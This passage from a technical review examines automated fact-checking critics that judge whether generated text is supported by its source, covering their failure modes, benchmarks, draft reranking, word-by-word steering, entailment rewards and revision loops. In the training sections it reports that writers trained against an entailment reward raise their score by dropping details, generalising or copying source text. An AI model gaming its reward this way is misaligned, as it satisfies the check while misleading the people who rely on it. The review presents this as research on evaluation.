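The critic's instructions can also contribute to mistakes. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) had three small language models decide by majority vote whether to accept claims. One test added a self-contradictory statement, such as an impossible order of years or a wrong sum, to each of 300 correct claims. The reference text did not mention the added statements. When given the reference, the panel accepted 42 of the altered claims (14%). Without it, the same panel accepted only about 1%, but it was also stricter in general, accepting just over half of the unaltered claims.

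The prompt asked whether the statement was fully consistent with the reference, and it allowed only the answers "consistent" and "contradicts the reference". Neither answer fits a statement that the reference never mentions. This wording is a likely cause, though the experiment did not isolate its effect, because the panel did well on claims that the reference contradicted. It accepted none of the claims in which Zhou and Lin had changed a number or a name, such as a release date of July 14 for *Pacific Rim* when the reference gave July 12.

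Generated text can also be more precise than its source, which is harder to notice than other additions. *StepGap* (2026) describes a checker that combines an NLI model with a language model to check each step of an answer against retrieved evidence. In six of the checker's 13 misses, the evidence was less specific than the answer required. It might give only a person's birth year, for example, when the question asked for the full date. The evidence was about the right person and roughly the right fact, and the NLI model accepted the step.

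### Demanding that the source state everything

Critics that are too cautious can reject claims that the document supports. For example, ClaimTrace checked the scientific claim that the 1,000 Genomes Project makes it possible to map rare genetic variants with larger effects than common ones. The document discusses both kinds of variant, and the claim is labeled as supported, but ClaimTrace rejected it because the document did not mention the number of genomes.

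Other critics also reject supported claims that the source doesn't state outright. In *PrefixNLI*, 43.3% of the cases in which the model wrongly denied support involved an inference that the source left unstated, often about time, causes or common sense. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that the supported claims MiniCheck rejected tended to be vague or to need an extra step of reasoning. *Beyond Questions* (2026) uses an NLI judge to measure how many reference facts language models can recall. In that test, 7% of the judge's explanations for "neutral" verdicts gave as a reason that the fact was not explicitly stated. Most of the other neutral verdicts were correct because the fact was missing.

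Large models sometimes flag a summary for what it leaves out. Peisakhovsky and colleagues examined 100 false alarms from each of their four models. In the two most common types, the model failed to draw an obvious conclusion from the source, or it treated an omission as an error despite instructions to check only the facts in the summary.

Unfamiliar terms can also make a critic reject claims that the source supports. Suppose a medical paper says that the trial excluded patients with a history of myocardial infarction, and the claim says that it excluded people who had had a heart attack. The two sentences mean the same, but a critic that hasn't learned the medical term will label the claim unsupported. Reliance on shared words can cause false alarms as well as missed errors.

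The evidence on vocabulary is less direct than the evidence on word overlap. Given the relevant sentences, the three judges in *JuryProbe* accepted on average only 74% of the supported scientific claims in SciFact. Given the full abstract, they accepted 79%, so missing context caused some of the false alarms. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) compares claims with their evidence in four datasets. Word overlap was lowest in ClimateCheck, which pairs informal climate claims with scientific abstracts, and was about half that of the next lowest dataset. Supplying evidence improved verdicts on a set of real-world claims but worsened them on ClimateCheck. However, the system retrieved documents by matching words, so it may often have found the wrong abstracts.

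Units and sums cause a similar problem, because the claim contains a number that the source does not. Rao and Callison-Burch give this example:

- Source: "The temperature at which water boils is 212F."
- Claim: "Water boils at 100C."
- Verdict of the 7B MiniCheck: unsupported.

ClaimTrace, with a seventh of the parameters, correctly accepted the claim, but its written reasoning includes the false statement that 100C "is equivalent to 100F" before it converts 100C to 212F. Both critics did little better than guessing on the mathematical claims overall. For example, ClaimTrace got a calculation wrong and so rejected a correct claim that a woman named Janet makes $18 a day at a farmers' market.

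### Errors in both directions

When the evidence for a claim is spread out, as with the Leeds clinic's 400 patients, a critic can fail to combine it or combine it wrongly. *StepGap* gives the example of a question about which of two people died later. The two dates are in different passages, and the NLI model, which checked each step against that step's own evidence, often raised a false alarm. Giving the critic both passages at once would help, but more material also allows more wrong combinations. The critic missed a wrong combination in another version of the asteroid summary, which calls the *research* groundbreaking. Both words are in the source, but the source calls the *mission* groundbreaking.

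Critics can miss errors of negation and time, where a small word changes the meaning. The critic also missed a summary's claim that the spacecraft "will return" its samples to Earth, although the source says that it later returned them. Zhou and Lin describe a scientific claim that a protein promotes tumours, when the study found that *losing* the protein does. Even when given the evidence, their individual judges accepted between 1% and 7% of such contradicted claims. The shortcut from MNLI, which associates "not" with contradiction, can instead produce false alarms. If the source says that a clinic is closed on Sundays, a model that uses this shortcut may flag the claim that the clinic does not open on Sundays.

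A critic can misjudge a claim when the evidence contains a pronoun but not the text that shows whom it refers to. Suppose an article says, "The minister met the mayor on Monday. She resigned the next day", and an earlier paragraph shows that the mayor was under pressure to resign. A critic that receives only the second sentence cannot tell who resigned, and may flag the true claim that the mayor did. If it receives both sentences but not the earlier paragraph, it may accept the false claim that the minister resigned. Methods that compare single sentences are the most prone to this error. *MiniCheck* found no gain from rewriting claims, but the rewriting replaced pronouns in the claims and not in the evidence, so the result does not rule out errors caused by pronouns in the evidence.

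### Errors before and after the critic's judgement

A wrong final verdict may also come from another part of the system. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, followed the evidence for 293 claims through a four-stage fact-checking system. Retrieval finds passages, search control decides whether to search again, a 9-billion-parameter model judges the claim, and fixed rules check the model's reply. If the reply does not justify its verdict, the rules change the verdict to "not enough information".

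The researchers first gave the system small collections of passages that human annotators had used as evidence. A single search returned the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence. More complex searches used two to nine times as many model calls and did not improve accuracy. With the single search, the system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence supported or refuted. The model had received the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of the 33, and the rules changed its verdict to "not enough information" on the other 18.

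One of the overturned verdicts concerned the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. According to the evidence, the holiday honours these contributions. The model's reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted, but the model returned "supported". Because no passage was marked as supporting the claim, a rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information". The same mismatch between reasoning and verdict occurred in five of the 18 cases.

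The next table shows how the rules changed verdicts on all 293 claims.

| Rule | Verdicts replaced | Correct verdicts lost | Correct abstentions gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one passage must match the verdict | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Reported statements need a second check | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Conflicting evidence needs passages on both sides | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The check on reported statements did the most harm. Words such as "said" and "declared" trigger it, and it tests whether the evidence establishes who said what and when. It blocked a correct refutation of a claim that a county's first coronavirus case "had been declared" by a certain date. It also blocked a correct verdict on "35% of revenue goes to states", because it treated "states" as a verb. On AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims, the rules together reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100. On the claims about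 Wikipedia they made almost no difference. Both counts come from the same replies, so the loss cannot be due to the model sometimes giving different answers to identical requests.

Most of these errors would not matter to a critic that checks only faithfulness. The evidence refuted 26 of the 33 claims, and such a critic would flag those either way. Of the ten correct verdicts that the rules removed, only two were "supported", and in both cases two passages each supported only part of the claim. In five cases like Labor Day, the model returned "supported" for a claim it had just refuted, and the rules prevented these misses.

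A larger model does not necessarily abstain less. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same claims and evidence. Annotators had labelled 215 of the claims as supported or refuted, but the systems built on these models ended with "not enough information" for between 17 and 82 of them. The 9B model had the fewest such verdicts, 17, while the 27B and 122B models of the same family had 37 and 28. The researchers did not check whether the evidence was complete, so some abstentions may have been justified.

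Retrieval mattered much more when the system had to search all of Wikipedia or large archives of web pages, where accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, depending on the dataset. In 65 of the system's 90 errors on claims with known evidence, the collection lacked at least part of that evidence or the search had not found it. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* similarly reports that replacing retrieved documents with the annotators' evidence raised the accuracy of language models by 14 to 22 points. A critic that checks a report against hundreds of pages also faces this problem, which is mostly avoided when checking a summary against one short document.

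Passages that are related to a claim but give no evidence about it can also mislead a critic. In the small collections, the system went wrong on 15 of 26 claims that lacked evidence but whose collection held passages about a similar claim, and on only one of the 39 whose collection held nothing on the subject. A retriever that always returns the closest passages it can find will regularly give a critic related passages that contain no evidence.

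### What explicit reasoning changes

Writing out the reasoning before the verdict helps a critic find more errors. Telling models to reason step by step raised their average F1 score from 0.46 to 0.60 in experiments by Peisakhovsky and colleagues. Most of the gain came from recall, which rose from 0.41 to 0.57. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed the most, finding 67% of the errors instead of 26%, while its precision fell from 78% to 66%. Asking for a list of errors also worked better than asking whether the summary contained any, because the models answered the yes-or-no question too cautiously and missed more errors.

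The most helpful steps seem to be those that make the critic return to the source. *CLATTER* tells models to split a claim, find evidence for each part, label each part and combine the labels. When these steps were added one at a time, on 100 examples from each of three datasets, splitting alone slightly lowered average accuracy. Distinguishing contradictions from missing support raised it to almost a point above the baseline, and requiring evidence for each part brought the total gain to 2.3 points. Two of the researchers checked the reasoning on 40 claims by hand and found that the full instructions raised the share of parts with correctly identified evidence from about 70% to 97% or more. Requiring evidence should help when a claim shares words with the source, adds unsupported details or depends on scattered evidence, because the critic must show where the support is.

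The benefit also depends on the model. Across the three full datasets, CLATTER's instructions raised the accuracy of four models trained to reason by an average of 3.8 points. Four ordinary language models improved on two of the datasets, but all four got worse on summaries of dialogue, one of them by 7.2 points. This may be because the rule for combining the labels is so strict that one mistake is enough to cause a false alarm.

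ClaimTrace generates reasoning before every verdict, but its most common errors on scientific and mathematical claims were still overcaution and poor arithmetic. Writing out a calculation makes a unit conversion possible, as the boiling-point example shows, but the model must also get the calculation right.

It can also introduce new errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found cases in which ClaimTrace confidently justified a verdict with statements that the document did not support. When Pavlíček and colleagues compared ten models, eight of them produced a total of 27 replies in which the verdict contradicted the model's own assessment of the passages. In 19 of these replies, the assessments pointed to the correct label, so a program that derived the verdict from the assessments would have done better than one that discarded the reply.

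Longer reasoning may also increase errors when the answer requires speculation. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 with and without extended thinking. With extended thinking, Sonnet's error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.1% on questions whose answers it could read directly from the context, but rose from 19.7% to 24.0% on questions about causes and effects. Opus showed the same pattern. The models were answering questions, not checking claims, so the result only suggests that longer reasoning may make a critic worse at judging causal claims.

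A critic may give the right verdict but explain it wrongly. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that small reasoning models often reach correct answers through steps that their source does not support, as ClaimTrace did with the boiling point. These steps do no harm if the system uses only the verdict, but a reviser that also receives the explanation may copy them into the text.

### What a benchmark score covers

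A critic can score well on a benchmark and still make some of these mistakes, because most benchmark claims test only a few of them. Before training ClaimTrace, Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning for 30,400 examples from nine datasets in LLM-AggreFact. They kept the 24,100 reasoning traces whose verdict matched the human label, then read 1,000 of the examples and identified six strategies. In direct matching, by far the most common strategy, the model finds a passage that states or contradicts the claim in similar words. In one example, the claim is identical to a sentence in the document. Combining several passages and checking a claim step by step were both much rarer.

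The datasets differ widely in the reasoning they require, and an average over all of them hides this. About half of the examples in AggreFact-CNN, where even the best published critic does poorly, required combining information. More than 70% of the examples in FactCheck-GPT involved noticing that the document lacked the necessary information, compared with fewer than 1% in AggreFact-CNN. Step-by-step checking was rare in every dataset. RAGTruth needed it most often, in about 0.9% of examples.

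The analysis probably overstates how much of the benchmark needs only direct matching, because Rao and Callison-Burch dropped the roughly 21% of examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label. Some of these had wrong or ambiguous labels, but others were probably hard claims that need more than matching. The traces also come from a single small model, and another model might have solved the same examples differently.

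Still, a good score on LLM-AggreFact mainly shows that a critic can find a relevant passage and compare it with a claim. It is weak evidence that the critic can check sums, unit conversions or conclusions drawn from several pages. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting results separately for each domain and adding claims that share many words with a document that does not support them. A team can run a similar test on its own texts by swapping two names in a supported claim, adding a true detail that the source lacks, or converting a figure to another unit. The critic should flag the first two and accept the third.

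## Can a critic guide the writing without a revision step?

A critic can influence a text without a revision step. It can choose among several drafts, steer the writer away from unsupported words during generation, or provide the signal used to train the writer. These methods require computation for checking at different times, and the critic's mistakes affect the text differently in each.

### Choosing among drafts

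A language model can write several drafts from one source, and a critic can then pick the draft with the most support. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, were the first to rerank summaries with NLI models. Their support score for a summary S with sentences s₁ to sₙ, given a source D, is

σ(S) = (1/n) Σⱼ max_{d ∈ D} N(d, sⱼ),

where N(d, s) is the probability that the source sentence d entails the summary sentence s. As in the simpler version of SummaC, the score takes the maximum over source sentences and the mean over summary sentences. The method outputs the candidate with the highest σ.

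The candidate summaries came from beam search, which keeps many of the most probable partial texts at every step, so the alternatives required no extra generation. Falke and colleagues had people judge whether five candidates for each of 200 news articles were correct. For 107 articles, the five included both a correct and an incorrect summary. The summarizer's first choice was incorrect in 42.1% of these cases. Reranking with BERT reduced that to 28.0%, but the four older NLI models helped little or made the results worse. One of them, ESIM, replaced 23 incorrect summaries with correct ones but also replaced 20 correct ones with incorrect ones.

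ESIM then failed to reduce errors on new articles. When it chose from 100 candidates for each of 100 articles, the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%, a difference of three summaries that could be chance. Using 100 candidates instead of five also created more chances for ESIM to rate an incorrect summary highly. Falke and colleagues did not have the BERT model ready for this test, so its better result on the first set remains unconfirmed.

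In one of their examples, an article reported that a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. A candidate sentence wrongly said that the home "was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five NLI models gave it an entailment probability of at least 96%, probably because nearly all its words are in the source.

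Better training data soon made NLI models more suitable for this job. Falke and colleagues had published 373 source sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. Their best model on this test, ESIM, preferred the correct sentence 67.6% of the time. In *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, Barrantes and Herudek (2020) reached 82.6% with a newer model trained on MNLI and ANLI, close to the 83.9% Falke and colleagues measured for people. Barrantes and Herudek tested only the sentence pairs and did not rerank whole summaries.

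Even a perfect critic can only choose a faithful draft if there is one. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. A text of 20 claims is fully supported 36% of the time, and at least one of five drafts is fully supported 89% of the time. For a report of 100 claims, the chance that at least one of five drafts is fully supported is 3%. Drafts from the same model also tend to share errors, which lowers the chance further.

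Choosing between versions of smaller pieces avoids much of this problem, because the writer can continue from the best version of each. *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) uses an NLI score to guide a tree search over possible answers. The score resembles the one above but replaces the entailment probability with a weighted sum of all three NLI probabilities, with a large negative weight on contradiction. This penalty may often have no effect, because the formula still takes the maximum over the pieces of evidence. A sentence that one passage contradicts can therefore get its score from an unrelated passage.

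### Steering word by word

A critic can also guide the model's choice of each next word, but entailment is hard to judge from an unfinished sentence. Suppose a source says that a clinic treated 400 patients, and the summary so far reads "The clinic treated no". The source supports the sentence if it continues with "fewer than 400 patients", but not if it continues with "patients". NLI models are trained on complete sentences and tend to give unfinished ones low entailment scores, whether or not they contain an error.

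Qiu, Embar and colleagues (2023), in *Think While You Write*, addressed this by having the writer guess how the text would end. Their method, TWEAK, generates descriptions from lists of facts. For each candidate next word, the writer quickly completes the text, and the critic scores both the text so far and the completed version. The candidate's total score is

log P(text so far | facts) + α [w · h(text so far) + (1 − w) · h(completed text)],

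where P is the writer's own probability, h is the critic's support score and α sets the critic's influence. In the version that uses both texts, w is the length of the text so far divided by the length of the completed text. If ten words exist and the guess adds thirty, the unfinished text counts for a quarter of the critic's score. Its weight grows as the sentence becomes easier to judge.

With an ordinary NLI model as the critic, the best variant of TWEAK for each of two writers raised an automatic faithfulness score by about 1.7 points. The texts became less similar to the reference descriptions. Human graders compared 127 outputs from one writer with those of ordinary beam search. Where they saw a difference, they preferred TWEAK 56% of the time for faithfulness but only 36% for readability. Qiu and colleagues then trained a critic on descriptions cut off at random points, some of which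 contained a deliberately altered fact. With this critic, the rates were 59% for faithfulness and 46% for readability, so training on unfinished text seems to help with both.

Guessing an ending for every candidate word is slow, and the guessed ending may contain an error that the text so far does not. The critic then penalizes a sound beginning for a mistake that the writing model might never have made.

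*PrefixNLI* (November 2025) removes the guess. It counts an unfinished text, or prefix, as entailed if some sensible ending would make the whole text follow from the source. "The clinic treated no" passes this test because the source supports at least one way of finishing it.

With this definition, the researchers could turn complete summaries into training examples. They took machine-written summaries with known errors and had GPT-4 mark the unsupported words. They also had GPT-4 write summaries with subtle errors. If the first error in a summary ran from the eighth word to the tenth, for example, they labelled every prefix of up to seven words as entailed and every prefix of ten or more words as not entailed. They left out prefixes of eight or nine words, which end inside the error, because their labels are uncertain.

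The resulting critic, MiniTruePrefixes, has 1 billion parameters and was trained to judge complete texts first, then prefixes. On prefixes from RAGTruth, its F1 score for finding unfaithful text was 47.6, compared with 33.3 for the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck. The early part of a sentence is still hard to judge. In roughly the first third, the F1 score was 27.0, but the same model without prefix training scored only 4.9.

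During writing, the critic scores each likely next word together with the text before it. If the entailment probability p is below 0.5, the method changes the writer's raw score ℓ for that word to

ℓ + λ log(p / (1 − p)),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1 and p = 0.1, the word becomes nine times less likely relative to the words without a penalty. In one example, the writer had produced "Former goalkeeper" and was about to add "Jeremy", a name the source did not support. The penalty led it to choose "Nicky", the correct name, instead.

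The next table shows the share of summary sentences that the 7B MiniCheck classified as supported, for three Llama models summarizing articles from the BBC (XSum) and from CNN and the Daily Mail (CNN/DM).

| Writer | XSum, alone | XSum, with critic | CNN/DM, alone | CNN/DM, with critic | Seconds per XSum summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 66.7% | 74.8% | 71.7% | 79.2% | 1.7 → 4.8 |
| 3B | 76.2% | 82.4% | 80.1% | 85.8% | 3.1 → 5.4 |
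| 8B | 81.5% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 90.8% | 5.3 → 7.2 |

MiniCheck is also an entailment critic, so it may share some of MiniTruePrefixes' errors, but ratings by GPT-4.1 also improved for every writer. Fluency scores and similarity to the reference summaries changed little. An earlier method that, like TWEAK, guesses how the text will end raised the 1B model to only 70.9% on XSum and took 114 seconds per summary.

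On XSum, the 3B writer with its critic matched the 8B writer alone in faithfulness and speed while using half the memory. *PrefixNLI* emphasizes this result, but on CNN/DM the 8B writer alone was both more faithful (87.9% against 85.8%) and slightly faster. The method is most attractive when memory is scarce or when a team already uses the largest model it can run. It needs the writer's raw scores for each word, which many commercial models do not provide.

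### Entailment as a reward

Training can teach a model to write text that the critic scores highly, so the critic doesn't have to run when people use the model. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) did this with reinforcement learning in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. An NLI model set the reward by comparing each summary with its article. This stage needs no human-written summaries.

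The NLI model judges complete summaries, so its reward arrives only at the last token, as the logarithm of the entailment probability. A very short or vague summary could score well on this alone. Roit and colleagues therefore started from a trained summarizer and kept the writer close to it. For each token y, the full reward is

(1 − α) · r(y) + α · log(P₀(y) / P(y)),

where r(y) is the entailment reward at the last token and zero elsewhere, P₀ is the original summarizer's probability for the token and P is the current writer's. The second term penalizes the writer for tokens that the original summarizer would have found unlikely.

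They trained one XSum summarizer with α = 0.1 and another with α = 0.2. The second also used more cautious sampling. For comparison, they trained an ordinary summarizer on all the human-written summaries and another on only those that the NLI model accepted.

| Training | Entailed, by the NLI model | Supported, by human raters | Length in tokens | Tokens also in the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
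| Ordinary | 63.9% | 27.3% | 21.7 | 68.9% |
| Ordinary, accepted summaries only | 74.5% | 31.3% | 20.7 | 69.2% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 20.1 | 72.1% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 17.7 | 75.0% |

Human ratings of summaries for 100 articles confirm that the reward made summaries more faithful. The raters also found the α = 0.1 summaries more concise and better at covering the important points. But the NLI model accepted far more summaries than people did.

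With α = 0.1, the summaries became 18% shorter and used more of the article's vocabulary, but the average copied stretch remained about one token long. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose NLI verdict changed during the more cautious training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27, the writing model had dropped a detail, such as the suspected crime in a report of an arrest. In 13, it had replaced a detail with something broader, so that astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". A small writing model with 220 million parameters shortened its summaries much more, to about half the length of the references.

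Most of the errors that remained after training were ones that the NLI model could not detect. Of the 100 summaries from the α = 0.1 writer, 39 were rejected by a majority of raters, and 28 of these had added a small detail such as a name, number or job title. One called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article did not give his job. The NLI model accepted most of these additions, so the reward did not penalize them and training could not remove them. The model probably missed them for the same reason that critics miss other plausible details the source never mentions.

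### Preference labels and better examples

A critic's scores can also determine which of two answers the writer is trained to prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the writer on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Xie and colleagues used their critic, FenCE, to build such pairs for a model that writes short biographies.

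The writer produces five answers to each prompt, and FenCE checks their claims against documents found with search tools. For each claim that fails, the method prompts the writer, without any documents, to judge whether the claim is true. If the writer outputs "unknown", the method deletes the claim; otherwise, it corrects the claim using FenCE's explanation. FenCE then scores all the original and revised answers by their share of supported claims. The writer trains on the best answers, then on preference pairs that each match one of them with a lower-scoring answer. Revision happens only while the training data are being made, and the finished model writes in a single pass.

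Asking what the writer knows matters because a model trained to state facts it barely knows may learn to guess, but deleting unfamiliar claims added only one point to the result. The table shows the share of correct facts in biographies of 100 people who were not in the training data.

| Llama 3 8B | Correct facts |
|---|---|
| Before training | 51.0% |
| Trained on revised answers | 58.9% |
| Trained on scored answers | 60.9% |
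| Revised and scored, correcting every failed claim | 64.4% |
| Revised and scored, deleting unfamiliar claims | 65.4% |

The number of errors per biography fell from 17.2 to 10.8, while the number of correct facts rose from 17.8 to 20.4, so the model did not improve by writing less overall. It did write less about obscure people and more about famous ones. The model received no source during the test, so the results show a gain in factuality but don't show whether the model would follow a given document more closely.

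The quality of the critic also mattered. Training on scored answers gave 60.9% with FenCE but 58.5% when an untrained Llama 3 8B did the scoring. More rounds of revision kept improving the training answers, but the trained writer stopped improving after the third round.

### Training on single sentences

A reward or preference for a whole answer does not identify the faulty sentence. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve*, therefore trained on pairs of sentences that continue the same partial answer. During training, the writer in their method, GenDiE, acts as its own critic. It scores each sentence by the probability it assigns to the words, on average, given the question, the retrieved passages and the answer so far.

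That score is unreliable at first, so the first round of training contrasts sentences from human-written answers with ones the model wrote without seeing the passages. In two later rounds, the model writes three versions of each next sentence and continues from each, producing a tree of answers. Li and colleagues pick the answer that best matches the known correct one. For training, they pair each sentence in that answer with any alternative version that scores lower.

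On ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers, an NLI model classified 57.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's output as supported after ordinary training and 69.2% after GenDiE. Training on whole answers gave 56.5%. In one example, the model trained on whole answers gave the iPhone's correct release date but added unsupported praise for a "revolutionary device". The model trained with GenDiE gave the release date and details of the announcement, all of which were in the passages.

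GenDiE's score can also guide the choice of sentences as the model writes. The model keeps its three best partial answers and tries three new sentences for each. Ordinary beam search raised the NLI score to 79.4%, and choosing by sentence raised it further, to 82.0%. The further gain was eleven points on ConFiQA, whose passages contradict what models learned in training.

Li and colleagues also used a large NLI model to choose the training pairs for one round. The score from that same NLI model rose to 70.3%, compared with 68.2% when GenDiE used its own scores, but the share of expected short answers found in the text fell from 43.6% to 42.3%. The differences are small, but they suggest that an outside entailment critic can favour sentences that are supported but don't answer the question.

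Flags on individual words allow still finer training. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to mark the unsupported words in machine-written summaries, and compared three ways of training on about 112,000 labelled summaries. Unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of each flagged word without penalizing the rest of the summary, worked best. If the writer gives a flagged word probability p, the loss is −log(1 − p), which increases with p.

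Work in 2026 has extended this to the reasoning that models write before an answer. In *GRACE*, training a 1.7-billion-parameter model only for correct answers improved its task performance but lowered the faithfulness score of its reasoning steps from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both faithfulness and task scores. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* uses Vectara's HHEM to check each sentence of the reasoning. It cuts the text at the first flagged sentence and has the model continue from the sentences before that point. A false alarm therefore discards a sound sentence and everything after it, but only during training.

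Copying has become a more serious problem with longer answers. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that the sentences a model wrote itself were unsupported more than three times as often as those it copied from retrieved passages. A model can therefore raise its reward by copying more. All the existing training methods in the comparison raised the reward, but two LLM judges preferred none of the trained models to the original. The paper's own method, which gives credit only for sentences the model wrote itself, was rated above the other methods but only level with the original model.

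Copying does not always increase that much. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) trained a medical model with an NLI reward and compared its sentences with the evidence that best supported them. The overlap rose only from 0.31 to 0.34, on a scale where 1 means identical wording. The sentences did not become vaguer either, since they named slightly more medical terms than those of a model trained only for correct answers.

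### Costs and inherited errors

The three uses of a critic differ in when the cost arises and in what happens when the critic is wrong.

| Use of the critic | When the cost arises | Effect of a miss | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among drafts | for every text | an unfaithful draft can win | a faithful draft can lose |
| Steering word by word | for every likely next word | the unsupported word stays | the writer takes another word, which changes what follows |
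| Training the writer | once, before use | the writer keeps making that kind of error | the writer learns to avoid some supported claims |

Training requires the least computing overall for a model that writes a great deal. MiniTruePrefixes added 1.9 seconds to each XSum summary by the 8B writer, or about 540 hours of computing for a million summaries. A trained writer needs no extra computing for each text, though the training itself can require a lot. Roit and colleagues used a summarizer and an NLI model with 11 billion parameters each. Choosing among drafts needs no training and works with any writer, including commercial models that output only text. A team can also replace the critic at any time, whereas a trained writer needs further training to benefit from a better one.

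The critic's random mistakes do less harm in training, where they partly cancel out over thousands of examples, than in choosing and steering, where each one can affect the text at hand. Systematic mistakes do more harm in training, because the writer learns them and repeats them in later texts. They are also hard to find with the same critic. Roit and colleagues' NLI model would have flagged only about 5% of the summaries from the α = 0.1 writer, although human raters found support lacking in 43% of their judgments. A team that trains a writer with one critic should check its output with a different one, or with people.

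## How does a loop of drafting, checking and revising work?

A critic loop runs only after the draft is finished. It needs no training and no access to the writing model's internal scores, so it works with any model that can follow instructions. But every round requires more calls to the critic and the reviser, and a revision can make the text worse.

### The procedure

Most loops follow the same steps:

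1. Write a draft.
2. Split the draft into claims and make each one readable on its own.
3. Fetch evidence for each claim, from the given document or through a search.
4. Score each claim against its evidence and flag those below the threshold.
5. Divide the number of unflagged claims by the number of all claims. If this supported share reaches a set target, return the text.
6. Otherwise, revise the flagged claims and go back to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, return the best version so far.

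The threshold applies to each claim, and the target applies to the whole text. A target of 100% matches the definition of faithfulness, but a single false alarm then sends a fully supported text back for revision. A strict threshold has a similar effect. In *RH-RAG* (2026), raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 made the NLI critic reject valid claims that used specialist terms, which led to needless revisions.

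One model can write, check and revise, or the steps can be split between models. In *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used MiniCheck to check summaries written by language models, and either GPT-4 or a smaller Llama model to explain and fix the errors.

The feedback can be a score alone, the flagged claim, a critique or new evidence. Wadhwa and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B two kinds of feedback on summaries of interviews and compared the results. When the feedback only pointed out the wrong words, GPT-4's rating of the summaries' faithfulness rose by 0.19 on a five-point scale. When it also explained each error and suggested a fix, the rating rose by 0.39.

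A loop must also limit how much the reviser may rewrite. Rewriting the whole text keeps it coherent but can introduce errors into sound claims, while editing individual claims can leave them inconsistent with the surrounding sentences. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes a compromise in which a model writes a correction plan for each flagged claim, then carries out all the plans in one rewrite that changes as little as possible.

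The loop also needs a stopping rule. It can stop when the draft reaches the target, after a fixed number of rounds, or when a revision brings no improvement. In the news system, most of the summaries that reach the target do so within two rounds. Some systems also decide whether to revise a draft at all. *Return or Revise?* (2026) trains a model to predict whether revising each draft answer will probably help.

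### Two rounds on one paragraph

Suppose a source says:

"The Northgate bus line opened in May 2023. On weekdays, a bus leaves the station for the hospital every 15 minutes. The line carried 310,000 passengers in its first year, about a fifth of them hospital staff. In the autumn, the council will decide whether to extend it to the university."

A model summarizes this in five claims. The loop has a threshold of 0.5, a target of 100% and a limit of two revisions.

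| Claim in the draft | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The line opened in May 2023. | 0.98 | supported |
| It connects the station with the hospital. | 0.94 | supported |
| Four buses an hour leave the station on weekdays. | 0.31 | flag (false alarm) |
| It carried 310,000 passengers in its first year, most of them hospital staff. | 0.06 | flag |
| The council will extend it to the university. | 0.12 | flag |

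The supported share is two out of five, or 40%. The source supports three of the claims, but the critic did not match "every 15 minutes" with "four an hour". The reviser receives the three flagged claims and the source, and the critic then scores the new versions.

| Claim after the first revision | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| On weekdays, a bus leaves the station every 15 minutes. | 0.97 | supported |
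| It carried 310,000 passengers in its first year, about a fifth of them hospital staff. | 0.95 | supported |
| In September, the council will decide whether to extend it to the university. | 0.35 | flag |

The supported share is now 80%. The false alarm did no harm because the reviser only moved closer to the source's wording, but a loop that deletes flagged claims would have lost a correct one. The last claim is no longer worded as if the extension were certain, but it has a new error because it says "September" and the source gives only the season. In the second round, the reviser changes "September" to "the autumn", the claim scores 0.97, and the loop returns the text.

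The loop ran a second round only because the critic flagged the added month. Critics often miss small, plausible additions like this one. If the critic had scored the claim 0.55 instead of 0.35, the loop would have stopped after the first revision and reported a supported share of 100%.

### Delete, replace or rewrite

A reviser can delete an unsupported claim, replace it with a sentence from the source, or rewrite it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* shows how these options differ, using a claim from a news summary: "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supports the possible prison term but not the arrest date.

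| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete | (nothing) |
| Replace | She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison. |
| Rewrite | She could face 15 years in prison. |

Deleting a partly supported claim also removes the part that the source supports. Rewriting or replacing the claim keeps that part but can introduce new errors, so the system tests each edit before accepting it. It checks for numbers, dates and names that are absent from the source, then uses the critic to score the new wording. If a rewrite fails, the system tries a replacement, and if that fails too, it deletes the claim.

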